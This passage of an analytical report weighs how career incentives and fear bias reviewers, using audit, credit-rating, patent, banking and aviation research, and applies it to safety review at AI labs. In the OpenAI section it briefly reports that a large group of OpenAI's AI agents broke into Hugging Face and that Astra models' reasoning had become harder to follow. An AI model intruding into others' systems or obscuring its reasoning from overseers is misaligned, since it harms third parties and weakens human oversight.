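As a simple illustration, an auditor's contribution could be modelled as competence multiplied by independence, each on an invented scale from 0 to 1. An average auditor who scores 0.7 on both would contribute 0.49, while a brilliant one who scores 0.9 on competence but 0.4 on independence would contribute 0.36. The real relationship may not be a multiplication, but the finding still weakens the argument that a rotation scheme makes up for its drawbacks by attracting better people.

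Whether managers accept a recommendation also depends on what it asks them to do. Suppose a career auditor tells a division to replace its payment system at a cost of $2 million, while an auditor who hopes to work there suggests a monthly check of large payments. The manager rejects the first recommendation and adopts the second. The hopeful auditor has the better record of getting her advice accepted, but the division may still be paying false invoices. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving managers the same recommendation from both kinds of auditor, but a survey about real recommendations can't, because the two kinds may have given different advice.

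Carcello and colleagues call their results the first empirical evidence of positive consequences from training grounds, although an Italian survey had already suggested a benefit. In *Factors enhancing the internal auditing function's ability to add value*, D'Onza, Sarens and Betti (2016) analysed answers from 78 chief audit executives about their relations with the units they audited, on a scale from a transparent relationship (lowest) to a partnership (highest). Relations were better where the company used internal audit as a training ground, where auditors regularly revised their methods, and where senior managers had a say in the audit plan.

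A good relationship between auditors and managers can help or weaken an audit. Managers who help plan an audit can direct it to the most serious risks, which they often know better than the auditors do, but they can also direct it away from their own problems. D'Onza and colleagues asked only the heads of audit, so their results can't show whether the audited managers also felt like partners, or whether a friendlier relationship led to better controls.

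### Risk as the audited managers saw it

In a later study, *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (2020), Carcello, Eulerich and the same colleagues compared business units that had been audited with similar units in the same company that had not. The head of each unit rated how its risk and performance had changed.

Comparing an audited unit with a similar unaudited unit in the same company helps separate the audit's effect from that of company-wide changes. For example, suppose the head of an audited unit rates its risk at 7 out of 10 before the audit and 5 afterwards. Over the same months, the unaudited unit's rating falls from 7 to 6, perhaps because the company has bought better software for everyone. The estimated effect of the audit is then a fall of one point, not two.

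Managers of audited units reported larger drops in risk and larger gains in performance than managers of the other units. Both benefits were greater at companies that used internal audit as a training ground, and at companies whose audit departments had had their own work checked in a quality assurance review.

This is the best company evidence for rotation, but its design supports the claim about audits much better than the claim about training grounds. Audits varied between units of the same company, but the use of internal audit as a training ground varied only between companies, so that comparison again depends on which companies choose rotation. Large companies with good training might get more out of their audits for reasons unrelated to promotion.

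The ratings also came from the managers whom the auditors had assessed. These managers know their units well and may notice improvements that no outsider could measure. But a lenient audit can lower a manager's estimate of risk. If an auditor finds three serious weaknesses and reports only one, the manager fixes it and believes the unit is safe. If a stricter auditor had reported all three, the manager might have fixed two and still felt less safe than before the audit.

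This risk is greater when internal audit is a training ground for managers. In the experiment by Hoos and colleagues, auditors in that setting gave recommendations closer to what management wanted. That should worry a board, but managers might rate the auditors highly for it. The audited managers' ratings can't show whether risk really fell or the report merely suited them. Counting later losses, fraud cases or safety failures over several years could show this.

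Little new company data appears to have been published since 2020. A more recent study, *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, returned to an experimental design. Participants thought managers were less likely to manipulate earnings where internal audit was not a training ground, but the effect depended on whether auditors checked the company continuously. Like the audit fees, this result concerns how much people trust the internal audit department.

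### How Johnson Controls defended rotation

Varun Laroyia rotated through the top internal audit job at Johnson Controls, an industrial company. The company hired him to run finance and information technology for the European and African division of its building-efficiency business. He later led internal audit for three years, then became group controller of the building-efficiency business, which had about $15 billion in annual revenue.

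Laroyia said worries about the objectivity of audit chiefs who move between finance jobs were mostly "irrelevant". In his view, rotation gives internal audit credibility with the business and gives a strong finance executive a wider view of the company. He thought the danger depended on the company's culture. If a company expects its auditors to be highly critical, a critical report helps the auditor's career, and if it doesn't, the audit department may be weak with or without rotation.

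This argument is serious and fits the theory that ambition makes a reviewer stricter when the future boss values strictness. But it depends on the company judging its own culture correctly. Laroyia had also benefited from the scheme, and he returned to the business where he had started, so for three years he was responsible for auditing his past and future colleagues.

Laroyia also cited the external review that the profession's standards require every five years. The company hired the Institute of Internal Auditors to do it in 2012, and he said the reviewers found no fault with the rotation model, which covered junior staff as well as the chief. The institute confirmed that it had done the review but does not comment on findings, so his is the only account of them.

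Even a clean review would be weak evidence of whether individual auditors softened their findings, because it mainly tests whether a department follows the profession's standards. The 2017 conference paper found that training-ground auditors did better on compliance but were less objective. Similarly, an outside assessor could confirm that a lab's reviewers had followed every step of the published procedure even if they had described a serious flaw as a moderate one.

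Other audit chiefs disagreed about rotation, and their views largely matched their own career paths. Steakley, who had led HCA's audit department for 16 years, said that people who audit their future bosses "won't tell the truth". Grocholski, who went on to a job under Dow's chief financial officer, said he had felt no conflict of interest. His statement is weak evidence, because participants in experiments by Moore and colleagues badly underestimated how much their role had biased them.

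Chambers took a position between them. He had seen audit chiefs from other departments bring fresh ideas and change how their companies assessed risk, but he thought rotation made them more likely to lose objectivity. He also estimated that financial matters made up only about a quarter of a typical audit department's work, so a finance executive's conflict of interest would not affect most of it. His institute advised audit committees to watch the area to which a rotating chief expects to return, according to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013). Similarly, a tester at a lab who hopes to join the coding team might still review an image generator well.

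### Objectivity against influence

If rotation makes auditors less objective but more influential, its net effect depends on the size of each change. In an invented example, a unit has ten weaknesses. A career auditor reports nine of them and managers fix half of those, or 4.5 on average. An auditor who expects to join management reports only seven, but managers respect her more and fix 70% of those, or 4.9 on average. The less objective auditor therefore leaves the unit slightly safer. If managers fixed less than about 64% of the second auditor's findings, the career auditor would do better.

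This calculation treats every weakness as equally serious. An auditor who wants a manager's goodwill is most likely to leave out the findings that would hurt the manager most, such as one that would halt production for a month. If those findings also concern the most dangerous weaknesses, the auditor could get more problems fixed and still leave the unit less safe.

The balance also depends on who uses the report. According to earlier research described by D'Onza and colleagues, senior managers want recommendations that improve their operations, while audit committees want an independent assessment of whether risks are under control. If a report covers only seven of ten weaknesses, a manager can still benefit from the advice, but the committee won't know about the other three.

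Internal safety review at an AI lab both advises researchers and informs the executive who decides on a launch. Influence matters most when a tester advises researchers early in a project, as OpenAI's Mark Chen wanted, and expecting to join their team later may help her influence them. When she reports to the executive, he needs a complete and accurate account of the dangers, which her good relations with the product team can't replace. If she persuades the team to fix nine flaws but doesn't report a tenth because fixing it would delay the product by two months, the executive may approve a launch that he would have stopped.

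## Raters, regulators and lenders who expect to change jobs

Credit analysts and patent examiners tend to go easier on the organisations that later hire them. But some of the same research finds that people with good outside prospects do better work on other organisations' cases. None of these studies comes from an AI lab, and most concern people who leave for another organisation. The studies have an advantage over the audit research because public records often link a person's decisions to her next employer. They also cover work in which people choose how hard to look, whereas the audit experiments gave every participant the same facts.

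### Two predictions and how to tell them apart

The common worry is that people favour a likely future employer. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former US congressman, as saying that criticising a company while hoping it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature". The rival prediction, which fits Che's theory of the ambitious regulator, is that people work harder to show a future employer their skill. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), a study of government lawyers, calls the first the "rent seeking" hypothesis and the second the "human capital" hypothesis.

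Comparing how one person treats her future employer and everyone else reveals more about favouritism than comparing people who moved with people who stayed. Those two groups may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't settle whether the movers favoured their future employers. Suppose a tester at a lab passes 90% of the coding team's models and 70% of other teams' models, then joins the coding team. General leniency can't explain that gap, but the coding team may build safer models. If her colleagues pass 75% of the coding team's models and 70% of the others, the coding team's better work explains about 5 points of her 20-point gap, and the other 15 look like favouritism.

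Testing whether people work harder requires a measure of accuracy, such as how often their decisions later need correcting. Both predictions can be true of the same person, who might be careful with most cases and generous with one.

Even in a good comparison, researchers can see where people went but not what they expected, so they miss everyone who hoped for a job and didn't get it. The cause may also run the other way, because a tester might join the coding team after its models impressed her.

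### Credit analysts

A credit-rating agency grades debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. In the years after January 2006, 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's joined companies they had helped rate, according to The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings given by analysts who later went to work for companies they rated with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If one agency raises a company's rating shortly before its analyst goes to work there, and a rival agency does not, better finances probably don't explain the increase. The study found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other companies.

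The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018). If the standard deviation were four steps on the rating scale, this would be like four in ten of these analysts rating their future employer one step too high. The weakness in this evidence is that an analyst may sincerely admire a company and want to join it for that reason. But Cornaggia and colleagues checked the inflated ratings against market measures of credit quality and found that they had also become less informative, so the analysts probably weren't seeing strengths that others had missed.

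Kempf found a benefit as well as a bias. She followed 245 Moody's analysts from 2000 to 2009 and examined their 24,406 ratings of securitised debt, which bundles loans such as mortgages into securities. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined a bank whose deals they had rated. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings after issue, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy by how much the team corrected their ratings.

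Banks were 5.5 percentage points more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than the average colleague rating similar products. That is a 78% increase from an implied base rate of about 7%. The result also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses.

To find out whether the prospect of a bank job caused the better work, Kempf compared each analyst's accuracy at times when the analyst's chances of such a job were higher and lower. One test used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the other used the departures of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. From both, she estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. The second test assumes that colleagues' departures affected an analyst's work only through the analyst's own job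 prospects. If Moody's also offered better pay or promotion to those who stayed, those offers could explain some of the improvement.

An analyst's optimism about a particular bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire her, but general optimism did not help her get hired. According to ProMarket, an online economics publication, analysts' work on their future employers' securities got worse only in their last year at Moody's. In an earlier version of *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2017) reported that an analyst was almost four times as likely to move soon to a bank whose products she was not rating as to one whose products she was. Most analysts therefore had little reason to please the banks whose deals they were working on.

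Much of Kempf's evidence compares analysts with colleagues at the same agency. If the hope of bank jobs had made all of them too generous, these comparisons would not show it, and agencies did badly overrate securitised debt before the financial crisis. Kempf thinks the revolving door was unlikely to have been a major cause of that overrating, and cites other research that attributes it to the agencies' dependence on fees from the issuers they rate.

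Stock analysts also favour future employers. Lourie found in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2019) that, in their last year before joining a company they covered, analysts slanted their profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations in ways that suggest they were trying to please it. According to Kempf's summary of an earlier version of the paper, they also became more pessimistic about other companies.

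Biwen Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, found that analysts about to join an investment firm wrote more favourably about stocks in which that firm had large holdings, according to IR Impact's *Sell-side analysts positive on buy-side holdings in year before career transition* (2021). They did this for stocks where they had the most influence, such as those of small companies that few other analysts covered. A lab's reviewer may have similar influence if she is the only person testing for a particular danger.

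### Government lawyers

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sue companies that mislead investors, and some later join private firms that defend such companies. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers and the commission's civil cases over false accounting from 1990 to 2007, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). Lawyers who later joined defence firms tended to be more aggressive than their colleagues. For example, they were more likely to refer a case to the Justice Department or name a chief executive as a defendant.

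This supports the prediction that ambition makes people work harder, but it doesn't test how a lawyer treats her future employer. As Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, the result is not specific to particular defendants, so lawyers who were aggressive overall might still have been gentle with clients of the firm they hoped to join.

A defence firm also has less reason than a product team to resent a tough opponent. Aggressive SEC enforcement brings the firm more clients and makes lawyers who know the commission's methods more valuable, whereas a severe safety rating mostly delays a product manager's work.

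Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a government watchdog, also objected in The New York Times that the study covered only cases that reached court, while former SEC staff often deal with current staff long before then. The data would not include a lawyer who did a firm a favour by dropping an investigation early. Similarly, a lab that checked only its reviewers' written reports would miss the tests they never ran.

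More aggressive enforcement also isn't necessarily better, because it is unclear how harsh the SEC should be. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Kempf cites studies of bank supervisors whose findings point in the same direction as those of deHaan and colleagues, associating leniency with worse chances of a job in finance.

### Patent examiners

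The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many later join law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million applications decided between 2001 and 2016 to the examiners who handled them and the firms those examiners later joined. The office assigns applications almost at random within narrow technical groups, so examiners can't easily pick strong applications from a firm they like.

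Patent examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than applications from other firms, when the average grant rate was 63%. The lowest estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications, and it allows for some firms filing better applications than others.

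Patent examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Their grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. An examiner who planned to move to Chicago, for example, couldn't know which firm there would have a vacancy, so she had reason to stay on good terms with several.

Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs that job prospects contributed to examiners' extra leniency towards future employers. This extra leniency averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. The difference suggests that examiners weren't only favouring firms they admired, since admiration shouldn't vary so much with the job market.

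The location of a patent examiner's university predicted where the examiner later worked. Examiners who left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not. The examiners had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so good applications from those firms can't explain their preference.

Leniency affected the terms of a patent as well as the decision to grant it. Examiners usually make applicants add limiting language, which lengthens the shortest independent claim by about 65 words on average. The increase was 11.5 to 13.9 words smaller when the applicant was the examiner's future employer. Similarly, a safety reviewer might approve a launch by a team she expects to join with weaker conditions than she would set for another team.

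The patents granted to future employers were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. Tabakovic and Wollmann report 21% to 27% fewer citations, but these figures are log coefficients, which convert to about 19% to 24%. The other patents these examiners granted received 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. One interpretation is that people who later leave are better examiners except when they deal with firms they might join. Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about this, since the two groups may differ in other ways, and the examiners who left also granted slightly more patents to everyone.

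Citations measure a patent's influence better than they measure whether the examiner should have granted it. The effect may also depend on weak supervision. Supervisors at the patent office have to approve each decision, but they are busy and the office rewards them for output, so approval is mostly a "rubber stamp". There might be less favouritism at a lab whose executives check the evidence behind a safety rating than there was at the patent office.

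### Auditors who join their clients

An external auditor may join a company that her firm audits, leaving her former colleagues to check the accounts she helps prepare. *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) examines companies with executives who had once worked for the audit firm. In 71.3% of these affiliations, an auditor had joined a client, and in the rest, a company had hired an executive's former audit firm.

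Companies with either kind of link were significantly more likely to receive a clean audit opinion, which means the auditor had no reservations about the accounts. The hope of employment can't be the whole explanation, because an executive who brings in his former firm need not have got his job through a lenient audit. Old friendships may matter, or the executive may know what his former colleagues will check. Auditors may also prefer to join healthy companies, which deserve clean opinions.

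For a lab, Lennox's results are more relevant to what happens after a reviewer moves. If a former tester runs the coding team, her old colleagues may go easier on its next model even if none of them wants a product job.

### Favouritism towards one employer and better work elsewhere

| Study | People | Treatment of the future employer | Work in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit analysts | Ratings too high by about 10% of a standard deviation | No evidence of inflated ratings |
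| Kempf | Credit analysts | Optimism about a bank's deal makes a job there more likely | 38–44% more accurate when job prospects improve by one standard deviation |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | No separate test | More aggressive |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | 8.5–11.9 points more patents granted | Slightly more patents granted, with 6–9% more citations |

The results conflict much less when treatment of a future employer is separated from treatment of everyone else. Kempf noticed that researchers tend to find favouritism when they study only people who dealt directly with a future employer, and a positive effect when they don't restrict the sample this way. Both predictions can be right, because a reputation for accuracy helps an analyst with most banks, while a generous rating helps her with the one she wants to join.

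Whether an organisation benefits overall from a reviewer's ambition depends on how much of her work concerns her future employer. In an invented example, an ordinary tester misses 20% of serious flaws. An ambitious tester misses only 12%, except on the team she hopes to join, where she misses 30%. If she divides her time equally among twenty teams, including that one, she misses 12.9% on average, far fewer than the ordinary tester. If she divides it equally between that team and one other, she misses 21%, slightly more than the ordinary tester.

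The average can also mislead an executive deciding on one launch. With twenty teams, the tester still misses 30% of the serious flaws in the product she hopes to work on, even though she does better on the other nineteen.

Restricting job moves could remove some of the extra effort along with the favouritism. Kempf argues that a ban on all moves to banks would weaken analysts' incentives more than a ban on joining banks they had recently rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that restrictions could deter talented people from becoming examiners, and they don't think their results alone justify such rules.

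Reforms aimed at conflicts of interest in investment banks' stock research give some indirect evidence that a rule against one conflict may push people towards another. The reforms did not ban job moves, but afterwards 31.1% of the star analysts who left research at these banks joined hedge funds and other investment firms, up from 24.1% before, according to a research summary from the Cato Institute. Zhang found favouritism before moves of this kind.

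More recent work shows that government officials' prospects of a company job vary widely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 298 of 500 companies had hired at least one former official for a leadership position. Many came from the military and the Federal Reserve, but few or none from the Federal Trade Commission or the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies also appoint 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after an agency's rules tighten by one standard deviation, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. They may want help following the new rules or softening them, but the hiring figures alone can't show which.

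### Why loan officers report bad news before they move

Expecting to be reassigned can also make people more honest. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected to be reassigned reported more bad news about their borrowers' ability to repay, and their reports were more accurate. The bank also relied more on their reports in its lending decisions.

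A loan officer has a reason to hide a borrower's troubles if they make her look like a poor judge of loans. Rotation gives her a reason to report them, because her successor will examine the same borrower. In the 2008 version of their paper, Hertzberg and colleagues explained that bad news harms an officer's career less if she reports it herself than if her successor exposes it.

Let s be the harm to her career from reporting the problem, e the harm if a successor exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. She reports the problem if q·e is greater than s. If s = 2 and e = 6, she reports it only if she thinks the chance of exposure is above one third. Without rotation, that chance might be 10%, so she keeps quiet. If rotation raises it to 60%, her expected harm from silence is 3.6, which is greater than 2, so she reports the problem.

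She reports the problem only if she knows that she will move, her successor has the time and motive to recheck her cases, and the bank can tell which officer hid a problem. If the bank would blame the right person only half the time, the harm she expects from staying silent falls to 1.8, and she hides the problem.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, tested the importance of blame using data on individual loans at a bank with mandatory rotation. Rotation can discipline officers when the bank has hard, verifiable information. When the information is soft, the bank can't tell whether an officer or her successor is at fault, so both may work less. Bhowal et al. found that rotation can worsen performance in this case.

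A loan officer's next job also differs from the role a safety reviewer expects, because the loan officer moves to another set of borrowers and doesn't go to work for the one she has just assessed. A safety reviewer who expects to join the team she reviews also loses its goodwill by reporting a flaw. Suppose that goodwill is worth 3 on the same scale. She then loses 5 by reporting the flaw and an expected 3.6 by hiding it, so even a 60% chance of exposure won't make her report it.

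The effect of rotation also depends on who takes over. A lab could assign the coding team's next review to a tester who doesn't want to join that team, and the first tester would then have to assume that the new one would report whatever she found. Rotation would be much less effective if everyone on the red team wanted to join the coding team.

### What differs inside one company

A credit analyst who leaves Moody's for a bank is no longer under Moody's control, but a reviewer who joins a product team still works for the lab, which can cut her pay or dismiss her if a flaw she played down later causes harm. Her pay probably also changes less than the analyst's, which would weaken the temptation to play down flaws. But the same senior executives may read her reports and choose her next job, whereas Moody's doesn't decide whom a bank hires.

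Promotion at Moody's is a closer comparison for that reason. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that the agency was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. These results cover corporate debt. For securitised debt, Kempf found no significant relationship between accuracy and promotion inside Moody's. The corporate debt results are correlational, but they suggest that a company can value good judgement and still penalise people who often bring bad news.

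A lab also has few reviewers and few product teams, so its reviewers are more likely than credit analysts to have recently assessed the team they join next, which is when favouritism is most likely. The small numbers also make favouritism hard to detect. Suppose five reviewers join product teams in a year, each having reviewed their future team six times. With 30 reviews and a normal approval rate of 63%, the rate would have to rise by about 17 percentage points before the lab could distinguish favouritism from chance. An effect as large as the one among patent examiners would usually go unnoticed.

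Accuracy is also harder to prove in safety review. A bank can see which analysts were right when borrowers default or Moody's corrects its ratings. A product manager rarely gets such proof about a safety rating, so he would struggle to identify the most accurate reviewer, but he would still know who had delayed his launch. Reviewers who hope to work for him therefore have less incentive to be accurate but just as much incentive to please him.

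The prospect of a later job is less of a problem for some parts of a reviewer's work. A red-team tester who gets a software agent to leak passwords can show a manager how she did it, and he may want to hire her for that skill. Her severity rating is much harder to check, so wanting the job may improve her search for flaws more than her ratings of them.

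## Pressure to defer when no new role is on offer

A reviewer who never wants to leave the safety team can still have reasons to soften a finding. Her current manager sets her pay, writes her appraisals, chooses which meetings she attends and may be able to dismiss her. Fear of losing a job can affect any reviewer, whether or not she hopes to move to another role. A ban on job moves would not reduce that fear, though it would remove much of the pressure that comes from hoping for a new role.

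The small model of a softened finding shows why this matters. Suppose each point of severity that a reviewer reports also costs her g in her present job, perhaps through a worse appraisal. She then understates the flaw by

(g + p(f − h)) / (2k)

With the earlier invented numbers (p = 0.5, f = 6, h = 2, k = 1), hope alone made her report a flaw of severity 7 as a 6, just low enough for the launch to go ahead. If g = 2, fear alone has the same effect, and the two together lower her report to 5. If the lab then bars her from ever joining the reviewed team, p falls to zero and she reports 6, which is closer to the truth but still low enough for the launch to go ahead.

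Most of the evidence on this kind of pressure comes from auditing, aviation and banking. Current and former staff at AI labs have described it, but no one has measured it at those labs.

### Auditors under orders

Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Fifty-five percent said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or modify an important finding, and 17% said this had happened three times or more. If each of them had faced the same risk every year for ten years, the 55% figure would imply an annual risk of about 8%.

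Almost as many, 49%, said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. This figure is the most useful one for a lab because the experiments with auditors headed for management couldn't test whether pressure stops people from examining a risky area. About a third had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

These figures count the instructions auditors received and don't show how often they obeyed. People who have fought with their managers may also be more likely to answer a survey about office politics. Rittenberg's later report *Ethics and Pressure*, which drew on a worldwide survey, put the share of auditors told to suppress or significantly change a valid finding lower, at about a quarter. An order to change a finding can come with a hint of promotion as easily as with a threat, so the surveys don't isolate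 the effect of fear.

In an experiment reported in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses to social influence pressure*, Lord and DeZoort (2001) gave 171 external auditors a case in which an account balance was materially wrong. Auditors whose superior pressed them to accept the balance were significantly more willing to sign off on it. Pressure from colleagues of the same rank had no clear effect.

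Nobody in that experiment offered the auditors a new job, so an expected role can't explain the result. Fear may not explain all of it either. In Kim and Ryu's theory, an instruction also contains information, so a junior auditor may reasonably think her superior knows something she doesn't. A young safety tester whose department head calls a flaw "moderate" could lower her own rating for the same reason, without feeling threatened.

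One possible remedy is to have reviewers report to the board instead of management. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*. They asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a company, with some reporting to management and others to the audit committee.

When the risk was high, auditors felt more personally threatened reporting it to the committee than to management. They also gave the committee lower risk assessments. Reporting to the committee is supposed to have the opposite effect.

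This is likely because a warning to the directors has larger consequences. An auditor can tell the finance chief that invoices look suspicious, and he can look into it quietly. If she tells the directors instead, they may demand an explanation from him and proof from her, and he still has influence over her career afterward. The researchers treated the committee itself as a possible source of the threat.

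Hoos and colleagues found that auditors headed for management gave the committee franker risk ratings, but the committee in their study already opposed the investment and so wanted a frank rating. Reviewers may find it much harder to be frank with a board that is undecided or wants the launch. At a lab, reporting to the board would therefore do little to reduce a reviewer's fear if executives still decided the reviewer's pay.

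### Boeing: certifying for the regulator on the company's payroll

Boeing is an example of how pressure to defer works when reviewers have a formal duty to someone other than their employer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, known as unit members, check aircraft designs and issue approvals on its behalf.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine this arrangement. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of company documents, and published its report in February 2024. The panel did not investigate the accidents or try to show that any particular unit member had approved an unsafe part.

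Boeing had restructured the management of unit members, which in the panel's view left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But some remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking sets the order in which employees lose their work when the company cuts staff.

Suppose an engineer's refusal to approve a part delays a delivery by three weeks. A year later the company cuts 10% of her department, and she loses her job because her manager ranked her 92nd out of 100. He may have had good reasons for the ranking, and nobody threatened her. Her colleagues will still notice that she was laid off, and an investigator would struggle to prove retaliation.

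The panel established that the opportunity existed, but not how often managers used it. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in a November 2016 Boeing survey of its own certification staff, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey came before the restructuring, and perceived pressure is not evidence of a bad approval.

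The unit members are a good parallel for safety reviewers who have an independent reporting line but an ordinary employment contract. The unit members are better protected in one respect, because the FAA can check their decisions and withdraw Boeing's authority, while a lab's reviewers have no such regulator.

### HBOS: risk managers with little standing

At the British bank HBOS, risk managers' low rank was more of a problem than threats to them as individuals. HBOS lent heavily against commercial property and needed a rescue in 2008. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the bank's failure in *'An accident waiting to happen'* (2013).

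The commission called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness". The function had low status compared with the lending divisions, which largely controlled their own risks. The commission concluded that the bank's leaders had designed it this way. It also found that successive group risk directors had lacked the expertise the job required.

A risk manager with no new role on offer may stay quiet even if she doesn't fear dismissal. If she tells the head of corporate lending that a £400 million property loan is too risky, he can point out that his division earns much of the bank's profit and that she has never made a loan of that kind. If she expects to lose the argument, she may decide to save her objections for something worse.

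Paul Moore, who ran regulatory risk at HBOS, later told Parliament that the bank had removed him in retaliation for warning that it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was dangerous. HBOS denied this and cited an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG that did not support his claims. The commission's finding about the status of risk managers doesn't depend on who was right about his departure.

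HBOS also shows how hard it can be to separate fear of losing a job from hope of getting a better one. Jo Dawson, who became group risk director after Moore left, had come from the sales side of the bank and later ran one of its business divisions. A risk manager watching might conclude that warnings ended Moore's career and that business experience helped Dawson's. The commission did not show that Dawson or anyone else had softened an assessment to get a better job, and inexperience alone could have produced many of the same failures.

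### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. By their own account, Balesni worked on evaluations of whether models behave as intended, and Wang co-led the programme that writes safety cases. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of Astra and similar models had become harder to follow. At least part of their work was therefore internal safety review.

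Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July attack in which a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was its technical contact.

The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, which Hindustan Times carried, begins on 1 September, when a news site reported, based on a leak, that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

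Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* lists the different reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them. Korbak said the company cited how he had communicated with METR, though he described that communication as his job. Balesni said it told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email.

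In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak. They write that Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove her access, and reported the mistake within minutes, and that Balesni had discussed his outside work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The letter mostly defends their conduct and doesn't directly accuse OpenAI of retaliation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a separate post in which Balesni does make that accusation, writing that the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety" over its near-term interests.

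OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

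Some circumstantial evidence favors OpenAI, which would have had many other people to dismiss if it punished criticism as such. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition to slow down AI development. Nothing suggests that the company dismissed them for it. Korbak had also written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so, according to the newsletter thezvi.

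But besides signing, these three were pressing for specific limits on how companies build models and for outsiders to see more of OpenAI's work. The same newsletter cites the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who says the company used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to the board. His case makes the suspicion more reasonable, although it too rests largely on his own account.

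OpenAI still has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or whether any of it reached someone who should not have had it. It is also unknown whether other employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, which would be the best test of whether the company applied its rules evenly. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November.

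The firings might have resulted from investigators' mistakes rather than misconduct or retaliation. Balesni said part of him wished that it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators looking for a leak could have mistaken ordinary caution for concealment, even if no executive wanted to silence anyone.

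### Fear without proof

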